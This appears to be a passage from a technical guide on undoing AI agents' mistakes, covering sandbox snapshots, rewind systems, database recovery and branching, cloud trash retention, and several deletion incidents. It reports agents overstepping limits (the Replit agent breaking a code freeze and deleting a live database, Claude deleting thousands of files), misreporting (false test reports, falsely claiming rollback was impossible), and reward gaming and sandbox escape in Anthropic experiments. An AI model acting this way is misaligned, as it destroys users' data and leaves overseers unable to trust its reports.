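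Best-first search always picks the state with the highest score. Monte Carlo tree search also sometimes picks states it has rarely tried, in case one that scores poorly at first leads to a good result. Both constantly return to earlier states, which is why DeltaBox is designed to be fast.

A harness can also run several attempts at once from the same starting state. *Fork, Explore, Commit* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) describes BranchFS, a filesystem for doing this. It freezes the project folder and gives each attempt its own copy-on-write branch. When one attempt succeeds, for example by passing the project's tests, BranchFS applies its changes to the original folder. It then invalidates the other branches, because they started from files that are now out of date.

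Creating a branch in BranchFS took about 0.3 milliseconds, whether the folder held 100 files or 10,000. Committing 1 MB of changes took 2.1 milliseconds. BranchFS can't combine two attempts that each solved half of the problem. It also doesn't control running programs. Wang and Zheng propose a new Linux operation that would, but they had not built it when they published.

Reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, uses resets on a much larger scale. Each episode starts in a freshly prepared environment, where the agent attempts a task and a program scores the outcome. Training then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make high-scoring actions more likely. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that training uses replicas because production databases, live websites and financial services can't tolerate the mistakes of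 an agent that is still learning.

### Planarian

Guo and colleagues designed Planarian, the software described earlier for undoing database changes, for both exploration and recovery. A user, a harness or the agent can call its three operations: snapshot, rollback and fork. Each saved state, or "statepoint", covers the sandbox's files and running programs, and the changes the agent has made in a remote service.

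To take a snapshot, Planarian waits for tool calls in progress to finish and blocks new ones. It freezes the sandbox's programs, saves their memory with CRIU and takes a ZFS snapshot of the files. It also records how far the agent has got in its sequence of requests to the remote service. The statepoint becomes available only if all these steps succeed.

A rollback stops the sandbox and reverses the remote requests made since the statepoint, using the compensating actions Planarian recorded. It then restores the files and restarts the saved programs.

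A fork starts a second sandbox from a statepoint and leaves the first one running. If both sandboxes use the same remote database, each could overwrite the other's changes. Some database services, such as Neon and Dolt, can give each sandbox its own branch. If the service can't do this, Planarian blocks the new sandbox from using it.

Each statepoint also has notes that describe the saved state and what happened when the agent continued from it. In a game, a note might record that running straight ahead from that point ended in a fall. The agent can read the notes when choosing where to return, and the harness adds the relevant ones to its context after the rollback.

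Guo and colleagues tested this on three games with a limit of 100 steps. Whenever a game ended, the model could return to a statepoint or start again. With Planarian, it scored 15 times as much in Mario as an agent without snapshots, and 1.4 times as much in both Flappy Bird and a simplified Minecraft. Taking snapshots can alter a game's timing, so the researchers also ran a version that took snapshots but couldn't roll back. Its score fell between those of the plain agent and the full system, so rollback accounts for only part of the gain. Mario suits the method unusually well, because a player who dies early normally has to repeat the whole level to reach the same obstacle.

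To measure how much time snapshots add, the researchers replayed recorded runs and took a snapshot after each tool call. On nine system-administration tasks, Planarian added 1% to the completion time compared with a container that took no snapshots, while saving full copies added 20%. On 16 tasks that involved building and configuring software, Planarian added under 3% and full copies added 59%. Planarian added 3% on 50 database tasks, where it also had to reverse remote changes. Like DeltaBox, Planarian keeps the delay small by taking snapshots while the agent waits for the model's reply.

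### What the agent should remember

After a rollback, an agent's context still describes changes that no longer exist, but removing that record may lead the agent to repeat the failed attempt. Planarian keeps the full context and adds a notice about the rollback. Two other systems rewind the context and carry over only selected notes.

*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) saves the conversation and the project folder together as a checkpoint before each model call. When the agent decides it is stuck, it chooses an earlier checkpoint and writes a note called a "rewind memory", which might list ideas it has ruled out and alternatives worth trying. AgentRewind restores the conversation and the folder, then inserts the notes from this and all previous rewinds.

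The researchers tested it on MettleBench, their own set of 82 engineering tasks. Each task has 5 to 12 requirements, which a program checks in order whenever the agent submits its work. The program describes only the first requirement that the work fails. A run ends in failure if the agent fails the same requirement five times in a row.

With GPT-5.4, an agent that kept working from its current state completed 62.2% of the tasks, and AgentRewind completed 87.8%. The researchers then removed one part of AgentRewind at a time.

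| Version | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| No rewinding | 62.2% |
| Full AgentRewind | 87.8% |
| Rewinds the conversation but not the files | 43.9% |
| Rewinds the files but not the conversation | 65.9% |
| Rewinds both but keeps no notes | 51.2% |

Two of the partial versions did worse than never rewinding. Rewinding only the conversation leaves the agent with edits it has no record of making, the same mismatch described earlier for the invoice script. If the agent rewinds without notes, it may spend its remaining submissions on ideas that have already failed.

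One task shows why it helps to go back partway. The agent had to repair a library that reads astronomical images and then catalogue a set of files, leaving six deliberately damaged ones unchanged. It ran the catalogue program with the wrong setting, which overwrote the six files. An agent that carried on from there could only recreate rough equivalents of them, and it met 9 of the 10 requirements. A second agent restarted from the beginning after each failure, which brought back the original files but lost the finished repair. It met 8 requirements after 26 restarts. AgentRewind returned to the moment before the cataloguing, kept the repair, changed the setting and met all 10.

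MettleBench favours this approach because many of its tasks involve routine operations that permanently destroy data. The gain was smaller on Terminal-Bench 2.0, an existing set of command-line tasks, where AgentRewind completed 83.1%, compared with 78.7% for continuing and 70.8% for restarting. The tests set no limit on steps or model use, so they don't show how the methods compare when each is allowed the same number of steps and the same amount of model use.

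In *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection*, Yu, Yao and colleagues (2026) pay closer attention to which memories remain true after a rollback. Suppose the invoice agent discovers that `totals.py` reads its rates from a separate file, and then creates `new_rates.csv`. After a rollback, the script still works that way, but `new_rates.csv` no longer exists, so a note that records both as current facts would mislead the agent.

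Their system, RIR, therefore keeps a memory with four parts: the goal, reusable facts about the environment, a history of earlier attempts, and an analysis of the latest failure. The memory leaves out the agent's current state, which comes only from the restored checkpoint. If an observation depended on an action that the rollback reversed, the agent should check it again before relying on it.

RIR also takes the decision to roll back away from the agent. The agent can ask for a rollback, but a reviewer, which is a separate call to the same model, decides. The reviewer also steps in on a schedule, after *L* steps:

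*L* = *L*<sub>min</sub> + (1 − *ρ*)(*L*<sub>max</sub> − *L*<sub>min</sub>)

Here *ρ* is the urgency that the reviewer assigned last time, from 0 to 1. With the default limits of 4 and 8, a worrying run is reviewed again after 4 steps and a promising one after 8. If the reviewer decides to roll back, RIR looks for the latest checkpoint at which the cause of the failure is absent, to preserve as much good work as possible.

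Yu and colleagues compared RIR with five other methods on simulated household tasks (ALFWorld), simulated science experiments (ScienceWorld) and questions that require research with tools (GAIA). With DeepSeek-V3, RIR succeeded 69.4% of the time on average, compared with 62.9% for the best alternative, an ordinary agent with no recovery method. With two Qwen models, RIR led the best alternative by about 3 percentage points. It lost in one of the nine combinations of model and benchmark, scoring 50.7% on GAIA with Qwen3.8-27B, against 52.6% for Reflexion, a method that gives the agent written feedback on its failures. Yu and colleagues think this was partly because the limit of 24 steps left little time to benefit from a rollback.

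On ScienceWorld with DeepSeek-V3, the ordinary agent succeeded 67.9% of the time. Rollback without the notes raised this to 69.4%, notes without rollback to 70.5%, and the two together to 76.8%. Rolling back more often doesn't seem to help. GA-Rollback, an earlier method, succeeded only 53.5% of the time in this test, though it rolled back about three times per task and RIR less than once.

### A website that keeps the agent's orders

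Trial and rollback depends on three conditions:

- **The sandbox is closed.** An attempt must not affect anything outside it. BranchFS doesn't meet this condition by itself, because it can't take back network requests. Wang and Zheng suggest holding outgoing requests until an attempt succeeds, but an attempt that needs the reply in order to continue would get stuck.
- **Failure is detectable.** AgentRewind relies on an outside check to show that work has stalled, and most real tasks don't come with one. Wrong verdicts do harm in training too. According to the *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026), faults in the sandboxes gave a coding model incorrect feedback about 16% of the time. After engineers cut this to under 2%, training collapsed about a tenth as often.
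- **The reset is complete.** Leftovers can damage the next attempt or give away its answer. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (2026) describes sandboxes in which agents build the training environments for other agents. The system deletes the builders' leftover data so that the reference answers don't end up in the finished environment.

An online shop can break all three. Suppose an agent has to buy a printer cartridge. It opens a product page, clicks "Place order", realises that the cartridge doesn't fit and rolls back.

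*Enhancing Web Agents with Explicit Rollback Mechanisms* (Zhang, Fang and colleagues, 2025) describes WebRollback, a system that records the address of each page and returns the browser to the one the agent chooses. *STRUCTUREDAGENT* (2026) describes a web agent that also goes back by address. If either agent placed an order in an online shop and then went back, it would see the product page again, but the order would still be on the shop's server because only the browser was reset. The agent might not notice the problem, since the product page would look the same as before.

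Returning to an earlier page by its URL works well for finding information, where a wrong step leaves nothing to undo. On WebVoyager, a set of tasks on live websites, WebRollback raised the success rate of the model Llama 3.3 70B from 38.1% to 44.3%. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that many real actions are harder or impossible to reverse.

*WebOperator* (Dihan, Hashem and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a page's temporary state, such as its scroll position, from persistent state, such as data on the server. Its agent treats most buttons as potentially destructive and puts off clicking them while it explores safer options. After a click, it examines the requests the browser sent. A GET request normally only fetches data, whereas POST, PUT, PATCH and DELETE requests usually change something. If the agent finds such a change, it marks every earlier state as invalid and starts a new search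 tree from the current page.

WebOperator would stop the agent from planning as though the cartridge order did not exist, but it would not cancel the order. A badly designed shop might also cancel an order through an ordinary link that sends a GET request, and WebOperator's rules would wrongly class that as safe.

Meeting all three conditions requires a private copy of the shop, including its server and database, and a check on what the agent bought. The harness can then restore everything between attempts, and no real company receives an order. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to training language models, treats such a copy as essential for web agents, because an exploring agent might press a live "submit" or "delete" button thousands of times. The guide allows irreversible actions only in production, with limits on what the agent can do and human confirmation for risky steps.

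### Whether resettable practice teaches carelessness

When a harness resets a training environment, the model keeps what it has learned, including any bad habits. If the harness discards the environment after each episode, deleting someone else's files has no consequence for the agent unless the scoring program checks for it. When a careless shortcut raises the score, training reinforces it, and the model might later take the same shortcut on a live system.

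Damage can still count against an agent even if the environment is later reset. An agent that deletes a file it needs later in the episode will fail the task. A scoring program can also check that the agent left other things intact. In MettleBench, 110 of the 640 requirements are about preserving evidence. The concern is therefore greatest for damage that neither hinders the task nor affects the score.

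A direct test would train two copies of a model on the same tasks, resetting the environment for one and letting damage carry over for the other. It would then compare how the two copies behave on a system where mistakes last. No published experiment appears to have done this with language models.

The closest work is theoretical. In *Alignment by Socialization*, Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026) model an agent that repeatedly chooses between completing its task and following a rule of conduct. The agent counts how often its environment has rewarded each choice and gradually matches those proportions. Suppose people rewarded good conduct in 80 of 100 cases, so the agent puts the task first about 20% of the time. If it then trains in a sandbox that rewards only task completion, it will put the task first half the time after about 60 more cases. If people had rewarded good conduct in 800 of 1,000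 cases, the same change would take about 600. Longer experience of good conduct is therefore harder to undo, although violations become more common well before the halfway point. An agent that forgets older cases changes faster.

Brennan and colleagues also ran experiments with small neural networks, which suggest that both the training target and the retention of experience matter. They caution that these results don't establish that the same mechanism operates in deployed language models. The effect in their model also depends on what the sandbox rewards, so a sandbox that resets but penalises bad conduct would not produce it.

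The evidence that flawed scoring causes harm is stronger. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a model that researchers deliberately trained on 80 environments where it could earn a high score by cheating. In later simulations, the model broke out of its sandbox and attacked other systems in pursuit of its task. The same model before this training did not misbehave to the same degree. The experiment did not vary the resets, so it doesn't show whether they contribute. In September 2026, Anthropic also reported that some of its models had discounted signs that their surroundings were real, but it found no single root cause.

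If training teaches a bad habit, the developer may have to roll back the model itself. Anthropic did this in February 2026, when a model in training began writing notes to an imagined reviewer and adding excessive disclaimers to earn a reward meant for honesty. The company discarded three days of training, returned to a checkpoint from before the model learned the behaviour, and changed the training environments before continuing.

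## Returning a database to an earlier moment

Unlike a sandbox, a company's live database keeps recording new orders while the agent works, and restoring the database to an earlier moment can erase them. How much the company loses depends on whether the agent's change has already been committed and on how the company restores the old data.

### Transactions

A transaction takes effect completely or not at all. A program opens one with `BEGIN`, sends its changes, and ends it with `COMMIT` to keep them or `ROLLBACK` to discard them. Until the commit, other users normally see the old values. A program can also set a savepoint partway through and later undo only the changes made after it.

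An agent can therefore check a change before it takes effect. If the invoice agent's update should correct 400 rows but the database returns a count of 40,000, the agent can roll back and leave every row as it was.

A database can roll back a transaction only before it commits. After that, only another transaction can change the result. PostgreSQL and many other databases commit each command immediately unless the program has opened a transaction, so an agent that sends an `UPDATE` without opening one has nothing to roll back. In MySQL, commands that change the database's structure, such as `DROP TABLE`, automatically commit any open transaction.

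Leaving a transaction open until a person has checked the result isn't practical, because other programs that need to change the same rows have to wait. *BranchBench* (Ang, Durand and colleagues, 2026) adds that the database has to keep old versions of its data until the transaction ends, so it can't reclaim the space.

### Point-in-time recovery

After a commit, the usual way to return a database to an earlier state is to rebuild it from a backup and a log. PostgreSQL, a widely used open-source database, keeps a write-ahead log that records every change to its data files. The log exists mainly so that PostgreSQL can bring its files up to date after a crash by replaying the latest entries. PostgreSQL can also replay the log on a much older copy of the files, such as a backup.

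PostgreSQL's *Continuous Archiving and Point-in-Time Recovery (PITR)* explains what an administrator has to set up in advance. PostgreSQL writes the log in 16 MB files and must copy each full one to separate storage before reusing its space. The administrator also needs a base backup, a copy of all the data files. The administrator can make this backup while people are using the database, because replaying the log corrects any inconsistencies.

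Recovery then works as follows:

1. The administrator stops the server and, if there is room, sets its current files aside.
2. They put the files from the base backup in place.
3. They choose a target time, which must be later than the end of the backup.
4. PostgreSQL reads the archived log in order and repeats each change until it reaches the target.
5. The administrator inspects the result before letting users back in. If they chose the wrong moment, they start again.

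When recovery finishes, PostgreSQL begins a new timeline, a separately numbered series of log files. Otherwise, the restored database's log could overwrite the original's. Suppose someone drops a table on Tuesday evening, and on Wednesday the administrator restores the database to a minute before the drop. If they then need the data from Wednesday morning, they can still use the old timeline to restore the database to that point.

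Replay takes longer the older the base backup is. On a quiet server, a log file may take hours to fill, and a disk failure in that time would destroy changes that PostgreSQL hasn't yet archived. Administrators can limit the archiving delay to about a minute. The log doesn't record edits to PostgreSQL's configuration files, which need their own backup.

### A bad update at 14:03

Suppose the company keeps its invoices and customer orders in one database, with a base backup from 02:00. At 14:03:10 the agent's script commits wrong totals to 400 invoice rows. The accountant notices at 15:30.

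The administrator could restore the database to 14:03:09. PostgreSQL would load the backup, replay twelve hours of log and stop one second before the bad update. The totals would be right again, but the company would lose 87 minutes of good orders. The old log would still contain those orders, but PostgreSQL can't skip a transaction during replay, so recovering the orders this way would also bring back the wrong totals.

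It is usually better to leave the live database running and restore the backup to a separate server:

1. The administrator stops the agent and restores a copy to 14:03:09, which contains the correct totals.
2. They restore a second copy to just after the update. Comparing the copies shows which rows changed and what the agent wrote in them.
3. In the live database, they write back the old total wherever the row still contains the agent's value. If a colleague has edited the row since, a person decides what it should say.
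4. They make all these corrections in one transaction and check the number of rows before committing.

The company keeps its orders and stays open during the repair. The separate server needs enough space for all the original server's databases, because PostgreSQL's method can't restore only some of them. Deleted rows take more work to restore than changed ones, since deleting an invoice may also have removed its line items. Any report that another program produced from the wrong totals between 14:03 and 15:30 still needs correcting.

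### Database branches

Restoring a separate copy of a large database can take hours. Creating a branch instead is much faster, because copy-on-write lets the branch share all unchanged data with the original.

Neon, a hosted PostgreSQL service, keeps the write-ahead log on its own storage servers, which rebuild pages of data from it on request. Ang and colleagues explain that Neon creates a branch by marking a position in the log, and the branch records its own changes from there. The position can be in the past, so the company could open a branch at 14:03:09 and copy the 400 totals from it. Databricks, which bought Neon, offers similar branches in its Lakebase service.

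Neon can also rewind the main branch in a few seconds, but this interrupts existing connections. An option in Neon's restore command saves the state from just before the rewind as another branch. In the invoice example, that branch would still have the 87 minutes of orders.

Dolt, a database modelled on Git, stores its tables in the same kind of tree and creates a branch by adding a pointer to the tree's root. Xata and TigerData instead apply copy-on-write to the storage blocks underneath PostgreSQL.

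An agent can use branches to keep risky work away from live data in the first place. In an example from Ang and colleagues, an agent adds loyalty tiers to a shop's customer records:

1. It creates branch B1 and adds an empty column for the tier.
2. It creates B2 from B1 and fills in the column from customers' payment histories. Tests show that nearly everyone has landed in the lowest tier.
3. It creates B3 from B1, so the column is empty again, and fills it in using new thresholds.
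4. The tests pass, so it merges B3 into the main database and deletes the other branches.

### Why merging is harder than branching

Creating a branch can be as simple as saving a pointer, but merging it back means reconciling two databases that may both have changed. A three-way merge compares each row on the branch and in the live database with the version both started from. If only one side changed the row, the merge keeps that change. If both sides changed it in different ways, someone has to choose between the two changes.

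Changes to different rows can also clash. Suppose a customer has a credit limit of $1,000. The agent adds a $600 order on the branch, and the customer places another $600 order through the live site. Each order alone is within the limit, but a row-by-row merge accepts both and the customer owes $1,200. The branch and the live database might also have given the same number to different invoices.

Changes to the database's structure, or schema, cause further problems. If the agent replaces a `name` column with separate columns for first and last names, the names of customers who signed up after the branch was created will be only in the old column. The application's code also has to switch to the new columns when the database does.

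Of the production systems that Ang and colleagues compared, only Dolt had full built-in support for both comparing and merging branches. Neon had neither. A developer using Neon can keep the script that the agent tested and run it on the live database, but the live data may have changed since the test, so the developer still needs a way to undo the script's changes. Databricks' *Enabling evolutionary database development* describes one, which is to point the application at a snapshot from just before the change. Any orders placed after the snapshot would again be missing.

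### How much agents use branches

Agents created 97% of branches and 80% of new databases on Neon in October 2025, up from 0.1% of each two years earlier, according to SaaStr's *10 Interesting Learnings from Databricks' State of AI Agents 2026*. SiliconANGLE (2026) cautions that the Databricks report draws on the company's own customers and can't be statistically projected to all enterprises.

Pandis, Shamgunov and Xin report in *How agentic software development will change databases* that Lakebase projects have about 10 branches on average, and that some databases have branches nested more than 500 deep. These figures don't show how often anyone used a branch to recover from a mistake.

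Tree search strains database branching far more than ordinary development does. Ang and colleagues built five test workloads and gave each system two hours per workload, but none completed all five. In a search of 1,000 steps, Neon completed 33 before reaching its limit of 20 active branches. Dolt completed only 170 because its reads slowed as branches and changes accumulated.

The difference comes from the two systems' designs. Neon gives each branch its own computing capacity, which keeps queries fast but makes branches slow to create. Dolt creates branches almost instantly, but they all share one server. DAPLab's *Branchable databases aren't ready for agentic workloads* (2026), a summary by the same Columbia University researchers, dates the experiments to March and notes that Neon's documentation describes its limit as soft.

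*Git4Data* (2026) describes a later test in which 1,000 agents each created a branch at the same time. Branching itself added little overhead, and the bottleneck was the computing power and disk access that the agents shared. An agent that needs one branch to test a risky update is unlikely to reach any of these limits.

### How long the history lasts

Hosted services delete old history after a set period. The table lists the limits given in Neon's *History window* (updated November 2026), Databricks' *Point-in-time restore* and Replit's *Data recovery*. The Amazon figure comes from Neon's comparison of restore services.

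| Service | How far back a restore can go |
|---|---|
| Neon, Free plan | 6 hours, with at most 1 GB of changes |
| Neon, Launch plan | 1 day by default, up to 7 days |
| Neon, Scale plan | 1 day by default, up to 30 days |
| Databricks Lakebase | 0 to 30 days, as the user chooses |
| Replit, Core plan | Up to 7 days |
| Replit, Pro and Teams plans | Up to 28 days |
| Amazon RDS and Aurora | Up to 35 days |

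Teams on Neon's Scale plan can pay to keep 30 days of history, but a team that leaves the default unchanged can't reverse Tuesday's mistake on Thursday. Neon recommends considering 7 days for live databases, since errors may go unnoticed for several days. Setting the retention period to zero saves money but disables point-in-time recovery.

Keeping more history also means keeping more personal data. PostgreSQL's documentation warns that the archived log contains effectively everything in the database, so the company has to protect the archive as carefully as the database. A branch of live data gives the agent customers' real names and addresses unless someone masks them first. If the company has erased a customer's records on request, restoring the database to a moment before the erasure brings them back. The company needs to keep a list of such requests outside the database so that it can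 erase the records again.

### The Replit incident

In July 2025, an agent deleted a live database and then wrongly told its user that rollback was impossible. The agent belonged to Replit, a service where people build and host apps by describing what they want. The user was Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses.

SaaStr gives its own account in *Replit's new release address most of the challenges we hit vibe coding*. Lemkin had spent more than 100 hours over nine days building an app with the agent. He had declared a code freeze, meaning nothing was to change, and repeated the instruction eleven times in capital letters, but nothing in Replit enforced it. Replit also used a single database for previews, testing and the live app, so the agent could reach the live data while working on the code.

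During the freeze, the agent ran `npm run db:push`, which typically changes a database's tables to match their definitions in the code. The database lost records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies. The agent later wrote that it had "panicked" because the database looked empty. That explanation is weak evidence of what happened, since the agent had already produced false test reports and invented data. According to heise online's *Artificial intelligence*, Lemkin said the app was a demo, although it contained real data.

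The agent then told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the database. Lemkin tried a rollback anyway, and LatestLY's *Replit AI goes rogue* reproduces his 18 July post saying that it had worked. Accounts of the method differ. Fortune's *AI coding tool Replit wiped database, called it a catastrophic failure* (2025) describes a manual recovery, while heise online mentions a backup that Lemkin could import.

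Replit's design probably explains why the data survived. According to Neon's description of Replit's app history, Replit's checkpoints used Neon branches, with typically up to 7 days of history. Deleting a table adds an entry to the log but leaves the earlier entries in place. The Stack's *Vibe coding CEO deletes production database* points out that Replit's documentation already said a rollback reversed database changes. SaaStr reports that the agent had no access to this documentation, so its false answer may have been a guess rather than an attempt to hide the damage.

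Vanlightly argues in *Remediation* that an agent that misunderstands the system may be unfit to repair it. Vanlightly compares the incident with one in which Gemini CLI failed to create a folder, assumed it had succeeded and lost a user's files by moving them there. When asked to reverse the move, it looked for the files in the folder that had never existed. In both cases, the user needed information about recovery from a source other than the agent.

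Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said on 20 July that the deletion was "unacceptable and should never be possible". He said Replit had begun to separate development and production databases automatically. He also promised better rollback and a mode in which the agent could plan without changing anything.

According to its release notes, on 1 August Replit (2025) gave the agent access to its documentation and made it easier for users to tell the two databases apart. It added rollback suggestions a week later and a plan mode in September. In December, it made its new database the default for all new apps.

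According to Replit's *Development and production*, the published app now uses the production database while the editor uses the development one, so an agent's changes to the development database don't directly alter live data. Code the agent writes can still damage live data once the user publishes the app. SaaStr notes that a planning mode doesn't enforce a code freeze.

### When several stores have to match

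On Replit, restoring the production database and rolling back the app's code are separate steps. If the agent added a column and then changed the code to use it, restoring only the database leaves code that refers to a missing column. Replit tells users to restore the database, roll the app back to the matching checkpoint and publish it again.

Files can stop matching the database in the same way. An invoice row might refer to a PDF that the agent has since replaced. Neon (2026) announced file storage that branches with the database to keep the two in sync. DAPLab's *Statefork give agents a rewind button* (2026) points out that even an agent working mainly with data also installs packages, edits files and starts programs, and that a database branch covers none of these.

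Two databases may not match even if the administrator restores both to the same second. Suppose the company records orders in one and payments in the other. If an order commits just before 14:03:09 and its payment just after, the databases restored to that time will show the order as unpaid even though the customer has paid. The administrator can look for such mismatches by comparing order numbers. Before a risky job, they can avoid the problem by pausing new orders, letting payments in progress finish and creating a named restore point in each database. PostgreSQL accepts such a name as a recovery target in place of a time.

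## Trash, soft deletion and version history

The storage provider may still have the cloud folder that the agent deleted, even though restoring the invoice database would not bring it back. Most cloud services keep a deleted file for a while before erasing it, and many also keep earlier versions of changed files.

Soft deletion has three stages:

1. The service marks the item as deleted, or moves it to a trash area, and stops showing it in its usual place.
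2. During a retention window, a user can restore the item by removing the mark or moving it back.
3. When the window ends, the service purges the item, erasing the data permanently.

Business applications often mark deleted items with an extra database column. To delete an invoice, the application writes the date in the invoice's `deleted_at` column, and it shows only invoices where that column is empty. An agent that works directly on the database can easily get this wrong. It might include deleted invoices when it adds up the table, or run the SQL command `DELETE`, which removes the row, so the application can't restore it.

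Version history protects against overwriting by keeping the previous version each time someone saves a file. If the agent replaces every total in a spreadsheet with zero, the trash doesn't help because nobody deleted the spreadsheet, but the user can restore the version from before the edit. A file's versions usually go into the trash with it, so purging the file destroys them too.

### Delete markers in Amazon S3

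Amazon S3 stores files, which it calls objects, in containers called buckets. If the bucket's owner has turned on versioning, S3 handles overwriting and deletion in much the same way. Suppose the company keeps an invoice there as `1042.pdf`:

1. The company uploads the invoice, and S3 stores it as version A.
2. The agent uploads a corrected invoice under the same name. S3 stores this as version B and keeps A.
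3. The agent deletes `1042.pdf` without specifying a version. S3 erases nothing. It adds a delete marker, an empty entry that becomes the latest version, and anyone who requests the file gets an error.
4. The company removes the marker, which makes B the current version again. It can also copy A back if the correction was wrong.

If the agent's request does specify a version, S3 erases that version permanently. Erasing a version requires a separate permission, so the company can let the agent delete files without letting it erase versions. The agent also shouldn't have permission to change the bucket's lifecycle rules, which can make S3 erase old versions after a set number of days. Locks can prevent early erasure.

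S3 versioning is off by default. In a bucket where it has never been turned on, S3 keeps no copy of an object that someone overwrites or deletes.

### What the main services keep

Files stay in Google Drive's trash for 30 days. Once the trash is emptied, an administrator has another 25 days to restore them, according to Google's *Recover deleted files and folders for Drive users*. Restored files return to their old location, but the user has to share them again. Google has warned that a large restore might take several days. People without an administrator can ask Google to recover files they own, though Google says only that this may be possible.

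Shivaami, which resells Google's services, describes the same 25-day restore for Gmail. The table lists the standard limits for these and other services.

| Service | How long deleted items last | Who can restore them | Earlier versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Drive | 30 days in the trash, then 25 more | The owner, then an administrator | Uploaded files: 30 days or 100 versions |
| Gmail | 30 days in the trash, then 25 more | The user, then an administrator | None |
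| OneDrive, personal | 30 days | The user | The last 25 |
| OneDrive for work, and SharePoint | 93 days across two recycle bins | The user, then an administrator | Usually up to 500 |
| Dropbox | 30 days to a year, depending on the plan | People who can edit the folder | Same period |
| Amazon S3 with versioning | Until a person or a lifecycle rule erases them | Anyone with the right permissions | Same period |
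| Salesforce records | 15 days | The user or an administrator | Changes to selected fields only |
| GitHub repositories | 90 days, with exceptions for some forks | The owner | All commits |

SharePoint's second recycle bin helps when an agent deletes too much. If a user, or an agent with the user's permissions, empties the first bin, the files move to the second, where an administrator can still restore them until 93 days after they were first deleted.

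Providers sometimes shorten these periods. In October 2020, Google Drive began permanently deleting files that had been in the trash for 30 days, to match Gmail, according to a copy of Google's notice published by Suitebriar, another reseller.

### An error found after 45 days

Suppose the agent makes a mistake in the company's Google Drive on 1 March, and the accountant discovers it on 15 April, 45 days later. Whether the mistake can be undone depends on what the agent did.

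| The agent's action on 1 March | What happened next | Position on 15 April |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted a folder | Drive purged the trash on 31 March | An administrator can restore it until 25 April |
| Deleted a folder and emptied the trash | The administrator's 25 days ended on 26 March | Lost |
| Overwrote an uploaded file | Drive could erase the old version from 31 March | Probably lost |

The 30-day recovery period has ended in all three cases, and the administrator's extra 25 days allow recovery only in the first. Emptying the trash gave the company 30 fewer days to notice the mistake. The recovery period would have ended on 16 March for a deleted Salesforce record and on 2 June in SharePoint.

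A company that reviews its accounts once a quarter may not notice an error for 90 days, and even SharePoint's 93-day window would then leave only three days to act. Google says older data may be retrievable through Google Vault, which preserves an organisation's records under rules set by its administrators. Vault helps only if the company set up a suitable rule before Drive purged the files.

### How agents miss the trash

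The Recycle Bin in Windows and the Trash on a Mac mainly hold files that people delete in folder windows and other desktop programs. Shell commands such as `rm` and Windows' `rd` bypass the trash and delete files or folders directly.

A small slip in such a command can do great damage. After Claude Code deleted most of a user's Mac, Claude's diagnosis, quoted by Willison (2025), traced the loss to the command `rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/`, where `~/` stands for the user's entire home folder. On Google's developer forum, a user called Saw_Moe reported losing a week's work to an agent's `rd` command. Docker recounts that in early 2026 an investor, Nick Davidov, let Anthropic's Claude Cowork remove temporary Office files from a family computer, and the agent used terminal commands to delete a folder of 15,000 to 27,000 family photos.

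Programming interfaces can bypass the trash too. Gmail's interface has a `trash` request, which moves a message to the trash, and a `delete` request, which erases it immediately. Drive's `delete` request also skips the trash. An agent asked to delete something could easily choose the request with that name. The developer connecting the agent to the service can prevent this by giving the agent only the request that uses the trash.

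An agent told to free up space in Google Drive may also empty the trash, because deleted files count towards the storage limit until Drive purges them. Google says the "Empty trash" button deletes files forever, but an administrator can still restore them within 25 days.

When an agent saves a file very often, early versions can disappear from the version history. Drive may discard older versions of an uploaded file once it has stored 100. If an agent corrects 400 rows of a spreadsheet and uploads the file after each correction, it creates 400 versions in a few minutes, and Drive may discard the original. Uploading the file once, after the last correction, avoids the problem.

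Synchronisation keeps a folder on a computer identical to one in the cloud, so it also copies deletions. Stony Brook University's *Recovering Deleted Files from Google Drive and Restoring Previous Versions* explains that deleting a synced file on a computer also moves the online copy to Drive's trash. If an agent deletes a synced file with `rm`, the local copy bypasses the computer's trash, but the online copy normally still goes to Drive's trash, where it can be recovered.

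### 48,000 files in 103 seconds

In September 2026, a developer wrote on Reddit that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* is based on the post, which has since disappeared.

According to InternetUA's Ukrainian report *«Я щось зламав»* (2026), the project was software for analysing historical data on stock options. The developer had given Claude Code 11 repair jobs, and the first ten went well. The last was to rebuild a "mirror", a copy of the project for testing fixes without changing the original.

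The mirror contained 614 junctions. In Windows, a junction looks like an ordinary folder but leads to a folder somewhere else on the disk. These ones led to the live project. Antipov (2026), in *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов*, describes how the deletion unfolded:

1. The agent found that the existing script couldn't update the mirror in place, so it wrote a new script to delete the old mirror first.
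2. The script treated the junctions as ordinary folders and went through them into the live project.
3. It left the junctions themselves in place but deleted the files it found on the other side.
4. Its log recorded 55,550 deletions, of which 7,332 were files in the old mirror. The developer concluded that the other 48,218 were live files.
5. The agent told the developer that it had broken something, but by then the script had finished.

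The usual recovery methods were little help. A script that deletes files directly doesn't put them in the Recycle Bin, and Claude Code's rewind generally doesn't undo changes made by shell commands. The script had also deleted files in the project's `.git` folder. InternetUA reports that Git's index survived, so Git could still list thousands of file names, but the stored contents were gone. The developer admitted having no current copy on a remote server.

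Reddit users also suggested shadow copies and file-recovery software. Shadow copies are snapshots that Windows can make of a disk, and they help only if Windows made one before the deletion. File-recovery software looks for data that the disk hasn't yet overwritten. It often fails on solid-state drives, which may clear deleted blocks within minutes. The CyberSec Guru, a security blog, describes another deletion by Claude Code after which recovery programs found the file names but only zeros where the contents had been. No published account of the September case reports that the developer recovered the files.

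All of these details come from the developer. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* presents the losses as fact but relies on TechRadar, and Antipov notes that nobody has independently confirmed their scale. The mechanism is credible because a deletion script that doesn't check for junctions can behave this way. yurukusa, who develops a safety add-on for Claude Code, also lists an earlier report in which the agent followed a junction and deleted a user's entire folder.

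### The professor's lecture notes

William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, was luckier. On 5 November 2026, he posted on X that Claude had deleted a year of lecture notes and a current syllabus while he was at lunch the day before.

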